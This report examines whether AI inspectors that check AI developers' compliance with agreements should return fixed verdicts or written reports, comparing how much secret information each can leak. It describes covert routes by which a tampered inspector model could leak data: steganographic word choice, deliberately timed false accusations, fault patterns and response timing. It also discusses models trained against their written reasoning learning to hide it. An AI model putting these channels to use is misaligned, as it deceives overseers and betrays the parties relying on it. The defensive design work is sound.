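# Fixed verdicts or written reports from AI inspectors of AI development

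## What an AI inspector does and what its report can reveal

An AI inspector is an AI system that reads a developer's private material (source code, training logs, internal documents) and reports to an outsider whether the developer is keeping to an agreement about how it builds AI. The agreement could be a treaty, a national law or a deal between companies. The inspected party is the company or state whose AI development the inspector checks. The inspecting party is the state, regulator or rival company that wants to know whether the other side is following the rules. Many papers call them the prover and the verifier, respectively. Under a treaty between two AI powers, each state would be both.

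An AI inspector could return one word from a short list agreed in advance, or it could write a report that gives reasons. The choice is hard because the inspecting party fears missing a violation, which would let its rival carry on with forbidden work while it refrains itself, and the inspected party fears having its secrets stolen. According to Harack's *AI Verification* (2026), states worry that other states will exploit weaknesses in their industrial or military systems, and companies worry that competitors will learn the insights behind their lead. *Verification for International AI Governance*, by Harack, Trager and colleagues, calls this conflict the transparency-security tradeoff and treats it as the central political problem for some AI agreements. Nuclear arms inspectors faced the same conflict over warhead designs.

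### Why an AI system would do the reading

Human inspectors would remember what they saw, and Harack and colleagues point out that nobody can provably erase a person's memory the way an operator can wipe a computer. They do sketch a way to use people, in which assessors would work in a neutral data center and send out one bit per judgment. To keep assessors from leaking what they learned, a moderate rule would bar them from working for any state or major AI company for some years. An extreme rule would have them live and work for years in places cut off from outside networks, which Harack and colleagues consider unworkable in most situations.

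The other difficulty is scale. Training data and finished models run from gigabytes to petabytes, and Harack and colleagues doubt that a human reader would find much in them that the reader's own tools had missed. They are more hopeful about short documents, such as a plan for running a model.

Zero-knowledge proofs, a cryptographic alternative to an inspector, convince someone that a statement is true and reveal nothing else. But the statement must be in exact mathematical form, and "this training code punishes the model for what it writes" is not. Shumailov, Ramage and colleagues (2025) argue in *Trusted Machine Learning Models Unlock Private Inference for Problems Currently Infeasible* that a capable model could act as the trusted third party for loosely specified questions like this one, provided that it retains nothing from the data it handles, a fixed and checkable policy governs what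 information flows in and out, and the model is both trustworthy and good enough at the task.

They also concede that the resulting assurance is weaker than a cryptographic one, because it rests on a judgment about a model and its surroundings rather than a proof. Harack and colleagues add that an inspecting party would trust a purely automated check somewhat less than a human assessor with the same tools. So an AI inspector makes it easier for the inspected party to open its files, but gives the inspecting party somewhat less confidence in the result.

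### The secure enclave

Isolation and erasure come from hardware called a secure enclave, or trusted execution environment, which isolates a computation from everyone, including the machine's owner, and can prove which code ran. *Double Blind Evals* (Trask, Messing and colleagues, 2026) explains how it works. The manufacturer burns secret numbers into each chip, and the chip derives a private signing key from them. Each time an enclave starts, the chip creates a new key to encrypt the enclave's memory, and it destroys that key when the enclave stops. The chip also computes and signs a hash, or short fingerprint, of all the software in the enclave. Each party compares this fingerprint with that of the program it has examined and approved, and sends its data only if the two match.

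The guarantee fails if the chip's manufacturer and the machine's operator collude. Harack thinks it would be foolhardy to rely on current versions to withstand a determined attack by the United States or China. Erasure is also not always built in. Shumailov and colleagues wrote in 2025 that the enclaves on Nvidia's H100 and H200 AI chips had no mechanism to ensure that nothing carried over between sessions, so operators had to use measures such as cutting the power.

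Another limit matters more for the choice between verdicts and reports. An enclave blocks every exit except the one that the approved program uses. If both parties approve a program that sends out long reports, the enclave will let those reports out whatever they contain.

### Where the proposals stand in late 2026

No treaty uses an AI inspector yet, but existing prototypes each cover part of the job. *Attestable Audits* (2025) proposed running safety benchmarks inside enclaves and publishing signed results. In November 2026, Trask and colleagues reported what they believe is the first such test with real commercial secrets on both sides. An enclave on an H100 chip held Google DeepMind's model Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite and private test prompts from the benchmark organization MLCommons, and was designed to release only aggregate scores to the evaluator. A 2024 forerunner used only the small public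 model GPT-2 and five rows of test data. The November pilot is good evidence that two organizations will entrust valuable secrets to an enclave, but it isn't evidence about AI inspectors themselves, because the enclave ran a predetermined test of a model and nothing in it had to judge the company's conduct.

Two other prototypes use an AI model as the judge. In *Agentic Witnessing* (Rowstron, 2026), an AI auditor read the code behind 21 published computer science papers and answered questions such as whether the code implements the system that the paper describes. The code was already public, so the test put no secrets at risk. The prototype also relied on an outside company's model for the reasoning, which exposes some of the material to that company. *Auditor in a box* (Rinberg, 2026) presents a prototype in which a model with public weights runs inside an enclave and follows a plan that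 both parties have signed.

Other research on verifying AI agreements is cautious about timing. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (Scher and Thiergart, 2024) considered AI systems that work on sensitive data and output only a non-sensitive result. It rated the idea as medium feasibility, one to four years away, and said it still needed models that better resist jailbreaks, which are inputs crafted to make a model break its rules. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) laid out six separate layers of verification, from security features in chips to whistleblower programs, and warned that engineers had yet to build or stress-test many of the technologies. *US-China Verification of Frontier AI* (Shih, Song and colleagues, November 24, 2026), by American, Chinese and other researchers, still describes the mechanisms as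 varying in maturity and needing more research and testing.

After a summit in Washington in September 2026, the US and China agreed to set up a channel for AI incidents and scheduled an AI dialogue for November, according to ABC News' *China and the US agree to set up a new AI safety channel* (2026). On November 10, US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said the talks would cover how to assess advanced models before deployment and how to maintain human oversight, according to EconoTimes' *U.S. and China Plan AI Incident Channel for Advanced Models* (2026). An agreement to let one country's inspector, human or AI, read the other's training code would go much further.

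### One finding in three formats

Suppose a company has promised not to train its models against their written reasoning. Many models write out intermediate steps before they answer, and overseers read those steps for signs of cheating or worse. If the company penalizes a model in training for what the steps contain, the model may learn to write innocent-looking steps while behaving as before. In this example, an AI inspector answers the question "Did the company train any model against its written reasoning?" every quarter. Rinberg mentions a question much like this as one that an outside auditor could turn into a recurring automated check.

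The secret at risk is the company's training recipe: which data it uses and in what proportions, the order of the training stages, how it computes rewards, and the numerical settings for all of this. The inspector cannot avoid seeing some of this recipe, because it has to read the code that computes a reward to find out whether the reward depends on the model's written reasoning.

Say that this quarter the inspector finds one offending training run. As a verdict, the finding is a single word, "violation", from a list of four: compliant, violation, unsure, and error (for an inspection that broke down). As a form with five fields, it might look like this:

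| Field | Entry | Permitted entries |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Verdict | Violation | Compliant; violation; unsure; error |
| Training runs affected | One | None; one; two to five; more than five |
| Stage | Reinforcement learning (training by rewards) | None; pretraining; fine-tuning; reinforcement learning |
| Main evidence | Code and logs | Code; logs; code and logs; documents |
| Confidence | Above 95% | Below 60%; 60–80%; 80–95%; above 95% |

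A 500-word report on the same finding could contain a passage such as this invented one:

> The run began on August 9, between the model's training on mathematics problems and its training on long software tasks. A second model scored each answer from 0 to 10, and the training code subtracted a fifth of that score from the reward. The scoring model received the written reasoning along with the answer, so the penalty cannot have applied to the answer alone. According to the logs, the penalty was active for 1,900 of the run's 6,000 steps.

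A skeptical reader would most want the third sentence, because it rules out an innocent explanation. A competitor would learn from the sentences around it in what order the company trains its models and how heavily it weighs a penalty.

### Leakage capacity

One way to compare the three formats is by leakage capacity, the most information an output can carry. It is the base-2 logarithm of the number of possible outputs, measured in bits. The verdict in the example has four possible values, so it carries at most two bits (log₂ 4 = 2), as much as the answers to two yes-or-no questions. Rowstron's auditor, which can return only "true", "false", "unsure" or "error", has the same capacity per answer. Capacities add up over time, so four quarterly verdicts carry at most eight bits.

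The form has five fields with four permitted entries each. That makes 4⁵ = 1,024 possible forms, or ten bits of information, even counting contradictory combinations such as a compliant company with five offending runs.

A 500-word report in English is about 670 tokens, the words or pieces of words that language models write in. In a calculation about network bandwidth, Scher and Thiergart allow 17 bits per token for a model with a vocabulary of 128,000 tokens. At that rate, the report's capacity is roughly 11,400 bits.

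Suppose the most valuable part of the company's recipe is a list of forty numerical settings at 16 bits each, or 640 bits in all. Getting the list out would take 80 years through quarterly verdicts and 16 years through quarterly forms. A single report could hold the list many times over, but a text that used the report's full capacity would be gibberish, and nobody would accept it. Ordinary prose is predictable, and Scher and Thiergart expect it to compress to less than one bit per token. Even at half a bit per token, two readable reports could hold the whole list.

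Capacity is the most information an inspector's output can convey, and an honest inspector will usually convey far less. If the true answer is "compliant" 95 times in 100 and "violation" the other five, a correct verdict conveys less than 0.3 bits on average. Capacity also doesn't measure how much harm a disclosure could do. The 640 bits of settings may be out of date within a year, while a single bit revealing whether the company has adopted a certain technique could be very valuable to a rival.

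### Three ways for an output to leak

The simplest leak occurs when the report openly includes sensitive information, such as the order of the training stages, and the competitor reads it. This can happen without anyone intending harm, because the detail is there to support the finding. One-word answers can also leak information this way if the inspecting party may ask any question. Rowstron gives the example of asking whether the first bit of a secret key is 1, then asking about each subsequent bit until the whole key is known. The parties can prevent this by agreeing on the question beforehand, as with the quarterly one.

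An output can also reveal information indirectly, when a reader combines it with other knowledge. The form in the example mentions no settings, but a rival laboratory that has tried similar penalties may be able to guess which problem the company ran into during reinforcement learning. An "unsure" after three years of "compliant" suggests that the company has rewritten its training code. The time an answer takes could also reveal information, which the capacity figures above do not count. Rowstron suggests that if this is a worry, the auditor could always take the same time to respond, such as 20 minutes.

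Hidden encoding puts information in the choice of wording rather than in what the words say. If an inspector writes "began" to signal 0 and "started" to signal 1, ten such choices carry as much information as the whole form, and anyone who doesn't know the code sees an ordinary report. Harack and colleagues note that someone could also hide data in the last digits of timestamps or decimals, where readers would take it for noise. An honest inspector can leak information through the plain meaning of its report or through what readers infer from it, but hidden encoding normally requires that somebody has tampered with the inspector or trained it for the purpose, and that somebody on the outside knows the code.

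An inspector that can only choose a verdict from a fixed list has very little room to leak secrets, but it still could. In an example from a reader's comment on Rinberg's post, the inspector has a secret instruction to report that all is well unless the company has started using a certain technique, and in that case to accuse it falsely of something illegal. The company would win its appeal, but by then the other side would know about the technique.

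## The case for verdicts from a fixed list

People who favor fixed verdicts argue that they limit how much even a misbehaving AI inspector can leak. The inspecting party may have tampered with the model, somebody may have planted instructions in the files it reads, or the model may simply be bad at recognizing a secret. In each case, a short, ordinary program can block any output except one of four agreed words. The inspected party can then open its most sensitive files without first having to establish that the model reading them is trustworthy, which Shumailov and colleagues describe as an unsolved challenge.

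The inspecting party also gains, because a company that knows only two bits of information can leave is more likely to let the inspector read its training code, logs and perhaps internal messages, and an inspector that reads more can catch more. Rinberg proposes a similar approach for customers' chats. Some business customers insist that an AI company delete their chats at once, which prevents the company from spotting misuse that builds up over several messages. The company would instead keep the chats encrypted, and only an enclave that releases nothing except agreed answers could read them.

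### Why the limit holds whatever the model does

Someone who receives one of four verdicts can sort the possible contents of the company's files into at most four groups, and the verdict doesn't help them distinguish between possibilities in the same group.

The same limit applies to guessing. Suppose a rival's best guess at some secret has probability *p* of being right before the inspection. After a verdict with four possible values, the rival's chance of guessing right is at most 4*p*, even if the inspector chose the verdict solely to help the rival. This is because the rival has one best guess for each value, and the chance that the value appears and the guess is right cannot exceed *p*. Adding these chances for the four values gives at most 4*p*. If the rival started with one chance in a trillion, it now has at most four in a trillion. Each further verdict can multiply the chance by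 four again, which is why capacities in bits add up.

This reasoning holds for any model, as long as the verdict is the only thing that gets out and the program at the exit does what both parties think it does. A program that compares text with four permitted words takes a few lines of code, and engineers on both sides can read all of them. They cannot work out what a language model will do with an unusual input by reading its weights.

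### Trusted Capable Model Environments

Shumailov and colleagues generalized the idea in January 2025 and called it Trusted Capable Model Environments. Before entering any private data, the parties agree on the model, the exact prompt, the input format and the permitted outputs. In the simplest example, two millionaires want to know who is richer without revealing their bank balances. Each enters a whole number, the model is prompted to pick the larger, and the only permitted outputs are "first" and "second".

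Another of their examples is close to an AI inspection. A regulator wants to know whether a business stores its customers' private data safely, and the business wants to keep its other secrets. The model has read-only access to the business's code and database and can answer only YES or NO. If it answers YES, meaning that the business mishandles the data, both sides receive a notice. The parties can write the rule for acceptable outputs in a formal notation and check the model's answer against it in a separate enclave. For the question about training against written reasoning, the parties would fix the wording of the question, give the model read access to the training code and logs, and permit only the four verdicts.

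Shumailov and colleagues concede that such a system is weaker than cryptography. This is plainly true of the answer's correctness, since a YES may be a mistake, but only partly true of secrecy. A cryptographic protocol would ensure that the regulator learned the true answer and nothing else, whereas a tampered model could use its YES or NO to reveal some unrelated fact about the database. Still, if the enclave works, the model could reveal only one yes-or-no fact per run, because it has only two possible answers.

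### The one-bit release rule

Rinberg's "auditor in a box" implements the same rule in working software. Both parties sign a plan that breaks an inspection into steps. Each step either calls a named model with public weights, which must follow written rules, or runs Python code that both parties have approved word for word. The final steps filter the output. The filter can be deterministic code, which always treats the same input the same way, so the parties can limit what leaves to a single bit per run, "no matter what happens inside".

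Rinberg has a particular reason to want such a rule. The model's weights have to be public because both sides need to examine it. Either side can therefore practice on an identical copy until it finds a text that reliably makes the model misbehave. The filter cannot stop such an attack from producing a wrong verdict, but it limits what the attack can extract.

If outputs are tightly limited, the parties can even run code that one of them keeps hidden. Rinberg suggests that each side could install its own detector for planted instructions and keep its workings secret, as long as the detector can only read the data and return a very small output. Trask and colleagues' framework for testing confidential models similarly lets a party black out parts of its code if the enclave guarantees that the hidden parts call only functions from an agreed list, none of which can send data out.

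In one of the prototype's example plans, a user uploads her chat messages, an AI company may ask only what share of them concern work, and the enclave returns only totals. The prototype is evidence that the parts work together, but it doesn't yet show that they would withstand an attack. Anyone can sign in to the demonstration as both parties and see each side's data, and nobody with a motive to break the system has tried.

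### Checking every output before it leaves

Both these designs would probably rely on a commercial enclave, which is a poor fit for rival states. In *A System Overview for Near-Term, Low-Trust AI Compute Verification* (2026), a working paper from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a nonprofit that studies the risks of advanced AI, Cankaya doubts that either state would trust hardware vendors to withstand a foreign government, let alone the vendors' own. Cankaya therefore tries to do without any chip that both sides must trust.

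In this system, recording devices in the inspected party's data center send out only hashes of the network traffic. The inspecting party can later pick some hashes at random and demand an inspection of the data behind them. The inspected party then feeds that data into a sealed group of machines on its own premises. The group includes at least three separate computers with different suppliers and software: one trusted by the inspected party, one by the inspecting party, and one by a third party. Each computer receives the same inputs and reaches its own verdict, and nothing leaves the group unless the verdicts agree.

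The output then goes through a further check. An optical splitter, which is little more than two glass fibers fused together, gives the inspected party a copy of what the inspecting party's computer is sending. The inspected party compares this copy with its own calculation. Its equipment then converts the light signal into an electrical one and back into light before sending it on, which removes anything hidden in the physical properties of the original light. Another splitter returns a copy of the re-sent signal to the computer that first sent it, so that the inspecting party can check whether the message was changed along the way.

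This means a tampered computer can only send the same answer as the other computers or cause a mismatch.

The comparison also works much better for verdicts than for written reports. Three different models can agree on the word "violation", but they will almost never write the same 500 words. If the three computers instead ran the same model, set to produce identical text every time, a hidden flaw in that model could make all three write the same leaking report, which would pass the comparison. Cankaya expects the outputs to be minimal for this reason, and suggests that in a dispute they could be just the hashes of the offending data.

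Much of this system has been designed but not built. Cankaya calls the proposal a working draft and lists open problems throughout, including how to feed data and instructions into the sealed machines securely. *Securing deep third-party frontier AI evaluations* proposes a controlled exit for outside evaluators who need to examine a model's internal computations, but engineers have yet to build and test that design too.

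### How much more a report can carry

If the inspector answered the question about written reasoning every week instead of every quarter, a year of verdicts would carry at most 104 bits, at two bits each.

Most of the token sequences counted in the 500-word report's ceiling of about 11,400 bits are gibberish. A more realistic figure depends on how much choice a model has at each token when it writes normal prose. Researchers measure this choice as entropy, the average number of bits needed to specify which token came next, given the probabilities the model assigned. The entropy is zero if the model gives one token a probability of 100%, and one bit if it gives two tokens a probability of 50% each.

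Pang and Bai (2026) proved in *Provably Secure Steganography Based on List Decoding* that a message hidden in a model's text can use nearly all of this entropy. In their tests on three models with about seven billion parameters each, the hidden messages used 98–99% of it, or 0.67 to 1.6 bits per token. A detector they trained to tell these texts from the models' ordinary output did little better than guessing. At those rates, a 500-word report that looks normal could hide 450 to 1,070 bits.

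| Output | Capacity | Calculation |
| --- | --- | --- |
| One verdict with four options | 2 bits | log₂ 4 |
| A yes-or-no answer every week for a year | 52 bits | 52 × 1 bit |
| A verdict with four options every week for a year | 104 bits | 52 × 2 bits |
| A message hidden in a normal-looking 500-word report | About 450–1,070 bits | 670 tokens × 0.67–1.6 bits |
| A 500-word report, counting every possible string of tokens | About 11,400 bits | 670 tokens × 17 bits |

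So one report could secretly carry as much information as four to ten years of weekly verdicts. The 640-bit list of training settings would fit in one or two reports, but leaking it through weekly verdicts would take a little over six years.

The measured figures come from small models answering general requests. An inspection report written to a standard pattern would probably leave less choice of wording. The parties could reduce that choice further by making the model always write its most probable next token and letting the inspected party re-run the model to check that the text matches. That would remove nearly all the room for hidden encoding, provided the model is sound.

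The entropy figures leave out what a report discloses openly. They measure how much choice the model has given everything it has read, including the secrets. If the report has to state a training setting, the model has no choice about the digits, so they add nothing to the entropy, but a reader who didn't know the setting still learns all 16 bits of it. The 450 to 1,070 bits are therefore in addition to whatever the report reveals openly. A company that wants a guarantee rather than an estimate has to use the ceiling of 11,400 bits.

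### What explanations and free-text answers give away

Research on simpler machine-learning systems also suggests that explanations reveal more than answers alone. In *Model Reconstruction from Model Explanations* (2019), Milli, Schmidt and colleagues studied models that return a prediction with an explanation of how strongly each part of the input affects it. The simplest such model multiplies each input by a weight and adds up the results. Its explanation is the list of weights, so a single query reveals the whole model, while a yes-or-no label reveals at most one bit of information. For more complicated models, they found that copying a model from its explanations took far fewer queries than copying it from its predictions. In *On the Privacy Risks of Model Explanations* (2021), Shokri, Strobel and Zick found that some explanations of this kind can reveal whether a particular record was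 in the model's training data.

The parallel is loose because those explanations are lists of numbers about a model's own workings, while an inspection report is prose about someone else's files. The two studies support the general point that the reason for an answer can be many times more useful to a thief than the answer itself, but they give no estimate of how much an inspection report would leak.

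Duddu and He (2026), in *Trusted Model Environment for Private Semantic Computations*, studied a case closer to that of an inspector. They built a version of the environment that Shumailov and colleagues had described, but let the models answer in free text. Three open models with seven to nine billion parameters worked on private documents and were supposed to keep certain details, such as names, out of their answers. When Duddu and He used automated attacks to generate questions designed to draw out those details, the undefended models disclosed them in 49% to 100% of answers, depending on the model and the task.

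They then added two defenses. Extra training made the models more resistant to such questions, and another model checked every answer and rewrote any that seemed to leak a secret. Together, the defenses brought the average rate down to 5% or less, even when questions asked for the secrets in disguised form, such as spelled out or described indirectly.

That is a big improvement, and someone who favors written reports could reasonably cite it. But the rate was measured only on attacks that Duddu and He tried, and it may not hold for others. If an inspector under constant attack leaked something in 5% of its weekly reports, independently each week, the chance of at least one leak within a year would be 93%.

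The measurement also has two weak points. Duddu and He used the same type of model for filtering and for detecting disguised leaks, so a disguise that the filter missed might be missed again in the measurement. They also marked the sensitive details in advance with a tool that finds names and other personal information. No such tool exists for a training recipe, where the secret may lie in how several harmless-looking facts fit together.

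### How bits add up

A fixed list limits how much information the inspector can leak in each run, so the total also depends on the number of runs. At one verdict a week, a tampered inspector could leak 104 bits a year, which is too slow to steal the forty settings before they go out of date. But it could leak a 128-bit encryption key in 64 weeks, so the company would have to change its keys more often than that.

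Automation makes the problem much bigger. Cankaya expects an inspection system to screen millions of computing jobs a day. Separate yes-or-no verdicts on a million jobs could carry up to a million bits a day, as much as 88 written reports at their theoretical maximum. The requirement that independent computers agree would stop a tampered one from choosing those bits freely, but even a million untampered verdicts could together reveal detailed information about the company's work. An agreement would need to limit the number of verdicts released, for example to one covering all of a day's jobs.

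It would also need to hold the inspecting party to the agreed questions. *Enabling Verifiably-Scoped Monitoring through Large Language Models and Trusted Compute* describes a system for monitoring chat traffic that never evaluates a question outside the agreed scope. Both sides must sign any change to that scope.

### False alarms as signals

A tampered inspector could use its few bits to make a deliberate false accusation, as in the example of the company wrongly accused of something illegal. This stays within the limit, because the capacity figures count wrong verdicts as well as right ones. But a single false alarm can convey more than one might expect, because its date can also carry information. An inspector that can raise one false alarm in a week of its choice, or none, has 53 options over a year. That is 5.7 bits, enough to signal which of fifty techniques the company is using.

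The reader who came up with the false-accusation example also suggested a defense, in which five auditing companies from five countries would each supply a model. A verdict would go out only by majority vote, so at least three models would have to collude. The same reader thought that a leak of a few bits might be acceptable anyway. Cankaya is much stricter, and warns that even a single-digit number of bits could matter when the machines handle model weights, customer data and training data.

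Both can be right, depending on the secret. One bit can reveal whether a company uses a certain technique, but a few bits of a large model's weights are useless to a thief because the full weights fill many gigabytes.

### Errors and fault budgets

In Cankaya's design, a tampered computer could not release a false accusation, because the other computers would disagree and their disagreement would block the release. But the inspecting party would notice that no verdict had arrived, so the tampered computer could send one bit per session by choosing whether to make the session fail.

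Cankaya's answer is a fault budget. The parties agree in advance on a normal rate of faults, and a higher rate raises suspicion and leads to an investigation. This assumes that both sides want to cheat without getting caught. A side that didn't care about exposure could ignore the budget, but only until the other side ended the inspections.

A budget reduces the leak by less than the number of faults suggests, because the timing of the faults also carries information. With 52 weekly sessions and no limit, the pattern of faults could carry 52 bits. A budget of two faults a year allows 1,379 patterns (no fault, one fault in any of 52 weeks, or two faults in any of 1,326 pairs of weeks), which could carry 10.4 bits. The parties could cut this to 1.6 bits by releasing a single verdict for the whole year along with the number of faults (zero, one or two), but the inspecting party might then learn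 of a violation many months late.

The inspected party could abuse faults as well. If its computer is about to lose the argument over a violation, it can cause a mismatch and blame a malfunction. Cankaya points out that deterrence weakens when a cheater can explain anomalies away like this, but that an agreement would soon collapse if the inspecting party treated every bug as a violation. Before setting a sensible budget, the parties would have to test the system thoroughly to learn how often it fails on its own. Cankaya leaves open how much leakage from faults and retries, if any, would be acceptable.

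### Response times and other side channels

The timing of a verdict can carry more information than the verdict itself. If the inspector can release its answer at any second within an hour, it has 3,600 moments to choose from. That choice can carry 11.8 bits, about six times as much as the choice among four words.

Several methods can reduce the information that the timing of a verdict reveals. In Cankaya's system, the equipment that re-sends each output can send verdicts in batches or at random times. Duddu and He have the model pad every answer to a fixed number of tokens, so that each takes the same time to generate, and then remove the padding.

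A fixed schedule seems the best choice for a regular inspection. If a verdict leaves every Friday at noon, whether the work took an hour or four days, its timing reveals nothing. If the inspector hasn't finished by then, the exit program can send "error", which is already one of the four permitted words. Random delays would hide less, because someone who observes enough sessions may be able to average them out. Waiting until Friday should matter little, since nobody needs the result of a weekly inspection within seconds.

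Restricting the words an inspector may use cannot stop a computer from leaking information through its power consumption or electromagnetic emissions. Shumailov and colleagues list such leaks among the dangers for their own design. Cankaya would use physical safeguards against them. The sealed machines might fill only three server racks, few enough to guard with extreme caution.

For the much larger data center around the sealed machines, Cankaya considers it far more achievable to push hidden transmissions below kilobits per second than to eliminate them. A leak of one kilobit per second from the sealed machines would reveal the forty training settings in less than a second. In about eleven seconds, it could carry as much information as a 500-word report can hold beyond a one-word verdict.

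## The case for written reports

Supporters of written reports can accept all of these leakage figures and still doubt that a one-word verdict is worth having. After an AI inspector returns "violation", the inspecting party has to decide whether to protest, demand a repair, impose a penalty or leave the agreement. The right choice depends on details that a one-word verdict leaves out, such as what the company did, whether it meant to, and how good the evidence is.

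AI companies already let outside evaluators give reasons. Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, explained in *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) that it cannot publish everything relevant to its safety work, because some of it is commercially sensitive or would help malicious actors. It therefore gives evaluators deep access to its information and has them share "evidence and reasoned conclusions" about the risks.

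### What reasons add to a verdict

Take the question about training against written reasoning. Suppose the company wants to save money by making its models think more briefly, so it subtracts a little from the reward for every token a model writes before its answer. This penalty depends on the written reasoning, but only on its length. Inspectors could reasonably disagree about whether it violates the rule. A bare verdict of "violation" would lead the inspecting party to believe that the company had punished a model for what it wrote. With a report, both sides would know that the finding was based only on length, and they could then argue about what the rule should cover.

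The parties will also want to replace the model inside the inspector as better ones come out. Suppose a company receives "compliant" for four years and "violation" in the first quarter after a replacement. The company may have changed its training, or the new model may interpret the rule more strictly. Nobody can tell which from the verdicts alone, but with written reports, both sides could compare the old model's reasoning with the new one's.

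Reasons also help a reader judge how long a finding will stay valid. Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues (2026), in *Frontier AI Auditing*, want every finding to state its assumptions and to lapse automatically when those assumptions stop holding. A verdict of "compliant" might rest on the assumption that a single code library computes all the company's rewards. If engineers add a second library a week later, a reader who knows the assumption can tell that the finding is out of date.

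An inspector that can answer only one question can't report anything else it notices. Suppose the company stops its models from writing out their reasoning and has them do the intermediate work internally, in numbers that no overseer can read. The company hasn't trained any model against written reasoning, so the correct verdict is "compliant", although overseers have lost what the rule was meant to protect. Or suppose that nine days of training logs are missing. The inspector may reasonably decide that the remaining evidence still supports "compliant", but the inspecting party would want to know about the missing logs.

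A written report can also help a company that broke the rule by accident. For example, an engineer may have reused a scoring model that receives the whole transcript by default, including the reasoning. If the company is told only "violation", it would have to search all of its training runs for the fault, and there may be thousands. If the report identifies the run and the line of code, the company could fix the problem in an afternoon.

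The company may also be able to show that the inspector made a mistake. Brundage and colleagues would give companies a structured opportunity to correct factual errors, with safeguards against undue influence on the conclusions. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates advanced AI models, did something similar in a pilot with several developers. According to its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*, METR gave participants a draft a week before publication, explicitly as notice and not for approval, and made minor edits in response to their comments.

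Helping the company correct a fault reveals little secret information, because the company already knows its own training recipe. The inspector could send the full report to the company and only the verdict to the inspecting party. The main danger is then that the company learns from the report exactly how the inspector caught it, and so how to avoid being caught next time.

### When nobody has settled the rule yet

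A verdict needs a question with a definite answer, and much of AI safety doesn't have such questions yet. Cotra (2026), in *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, points out that companies don't usually make structured, standardized claims about safety that an outsider could confirm or refute. Researchers have no settled way to measure whether a powerful AI system might try to undermine human control. Companies report scores on alignment benchmarks, but it is hard to tell whether training only taught the models to do well on those benchmarks.

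Cotra worries that talk of "verifying" and "auditing" is premature, and argues that nobody can develop safety standards while relying on opaque judgment. If she is right, outsiders need to see evidence and argue about it before they can write the rules an inspector would apply.

In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed with Anthropic that its models as of July 15 posed a low risk of catastrophe, but thought it plausible that those models had already crossed a threshold Anthropic had set as an early warning. A fixed verdict of "compliant" would have left out the possible crossing, and "unsure" would have left out the agreement about the risk. Two separate questions would have captured both points, but only if someone had thought to ask them.

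Apollo Research, which studies AI systems that covertly work against their developers, proposes something closer to a verdict in *Principles for Embedded Evaluations* (2026). Evaluators would try to verify or falsify a developer's specific safety claims, but the results would still be public reports. If developers stated their claims precisely enough, an AI inspector could judge more of them with a single word.

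Cotra's argument is therefore much stronger for a broad question such as "Is this model safe to deploy?" than for the quarterly question about written reasoning. Two states that have negotiated a ban on a particular training method have already decided what to look for. They may still disagree about a borderline case like the length penalty, but they don't need a new science of risk to find a reward that depends on what a model wrote.

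### What present audits deliver, and who receives it

Brundage and colleagues offer the most detailed plan for such audits. Auditors would examine a whole company, including its internal use of AI and how it makes safety decisions, and check its claims against private information. Each report would follow a standard structure and set out the audit's scope, conclusions, reasoning, recommendations and level of assurance.

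The plan has four AI Assurance Levels, which differ in how much an auditor has to take on trust. At level 1, which matches the best current practice, the auditor depends heavily on information from the company and can draw conclusions mainly about a particular system. At level 2, the auditor sees more private information, relies less on the company's statements and can assess risks across the company. Levels 3 and 4 would leave still fewer assumptions unchecked, but neither is technically or organizationally feasible yet. Only at level 4 could the auditor be sure that the company had not deceived it about anything significant. Brundage and colleagues recommend level 1 as a baseline for all frontier developers and level 2 as a near-term goal for the leading ones.

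A verdict of "compliant" can therefore mean very different things. If an auditor with little access gives this answer to the question about written reasoning, it may mean only that the code supplied by the company contains no forbidden penalty. At level 4, it would also mean that the company wasn't running different code in another building. Two rival states would need something close to level 4, because each would expect the other to try to deceive it. However, the level depends mostly on access, so a report with excellent reasoning about incomplete files would still be a low-level audit. Supporters of fixed verdicts argue that a company will grant more access if less information can get out.

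Under the plan, a company's board and executives would receive the full report, and so would regulators in some cases. Other outsiders would get a summary or a redacted version.

The public is the main outside reader of METR's assessments. METR says its purpose is to inform the public about the capabilities and risks of advanced AI, and it has published a proposal for better informing people about the risk of losing control of such AI. In October 2026, Anthropic announced that it had begun giving a METR team access similar to that of Anthropic employees.

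The first results appeared on November 5 in METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), which examined how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's own research. METR was free to publish its highest-level conclusions about risk, but Anthropic removed most of the evidence behind them. METR kept the right to tell readers about the removals and to state whether its findings depended on the removed material. The public therefore received the conclusions, some of the reasons for them and an account of what was missing.

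These terms gave METR more freedom than some earlier ones. *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026) relied only on Anthropic's internal report, and the company could have vetoed the review's publication. Anthropic didn't use that power, and the reviewers changed none of their conclusions after the company commented.

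Other proposals would give outsiders more information. *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI*, by researchers at GovAI and elsewhere, recommends that evaluators with employee-like access publish detailed reports at least every quarter and have a clear way to raise urgent concerns. They would work inside the company continuously so that they could investigate new concerns and check whether the company had corrected old ones. AI Evaluator Forum's *Minimum Conditions for Embedding Evaluators* (2026), an open letter with more than a hundred signatories, asks for full editorial control and openness about methods and access. It also asks companies to let evaluators report disagreements with one another or with the company's employees, which a single agreed verdict would leave out.

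### The charge against Russia's 9M729 missile

In 2014, the United States accused Russia of violating the Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces (INF) Treaty with a new cruise missile. It withheld most of its reasons for years and then published some of them. The 1987 treaty barred the United States and the Soviet Union from having ground-launched missiles with ranges between 500 and 5,500 kilometers. These missiles particularly threatened Europe because of their short flight times (Vaddi and Perkovich, 2019).

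For more than four years, the public charge was little more than a verdict. In its annual compliance reports, the State Department repeated the treaty's terms and declared that Russia had broken them. In November 2017, a White House official identified the missile as the 9M729 but gave no other details. According to the Congressional Research Service's *Russian Compliance with the Intermediate Range Nuclear Forces (INF) Treaty* (2017), a briefing for Congress, analysts could only speculate that the missile resembled one of Russia's naval cruise missiles. The 2018 update noted that the State Department's latest report still lacked details about what the missile could do and didn't confirm press reports that Russia had deployed it.

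The United States had told Russia more than it told the public. In ODNI's *Director of National Intelligence Daniel Coats on Russia's Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces (INF) Treaty Violation*, Coats said that the United States had given Russia detailed information about the test flights. Russia acknowledged that the missile existed but denied that it could reach the banned ranges. An outsider who had only the American verdict and the Russian denial had little basis for judging which was right.

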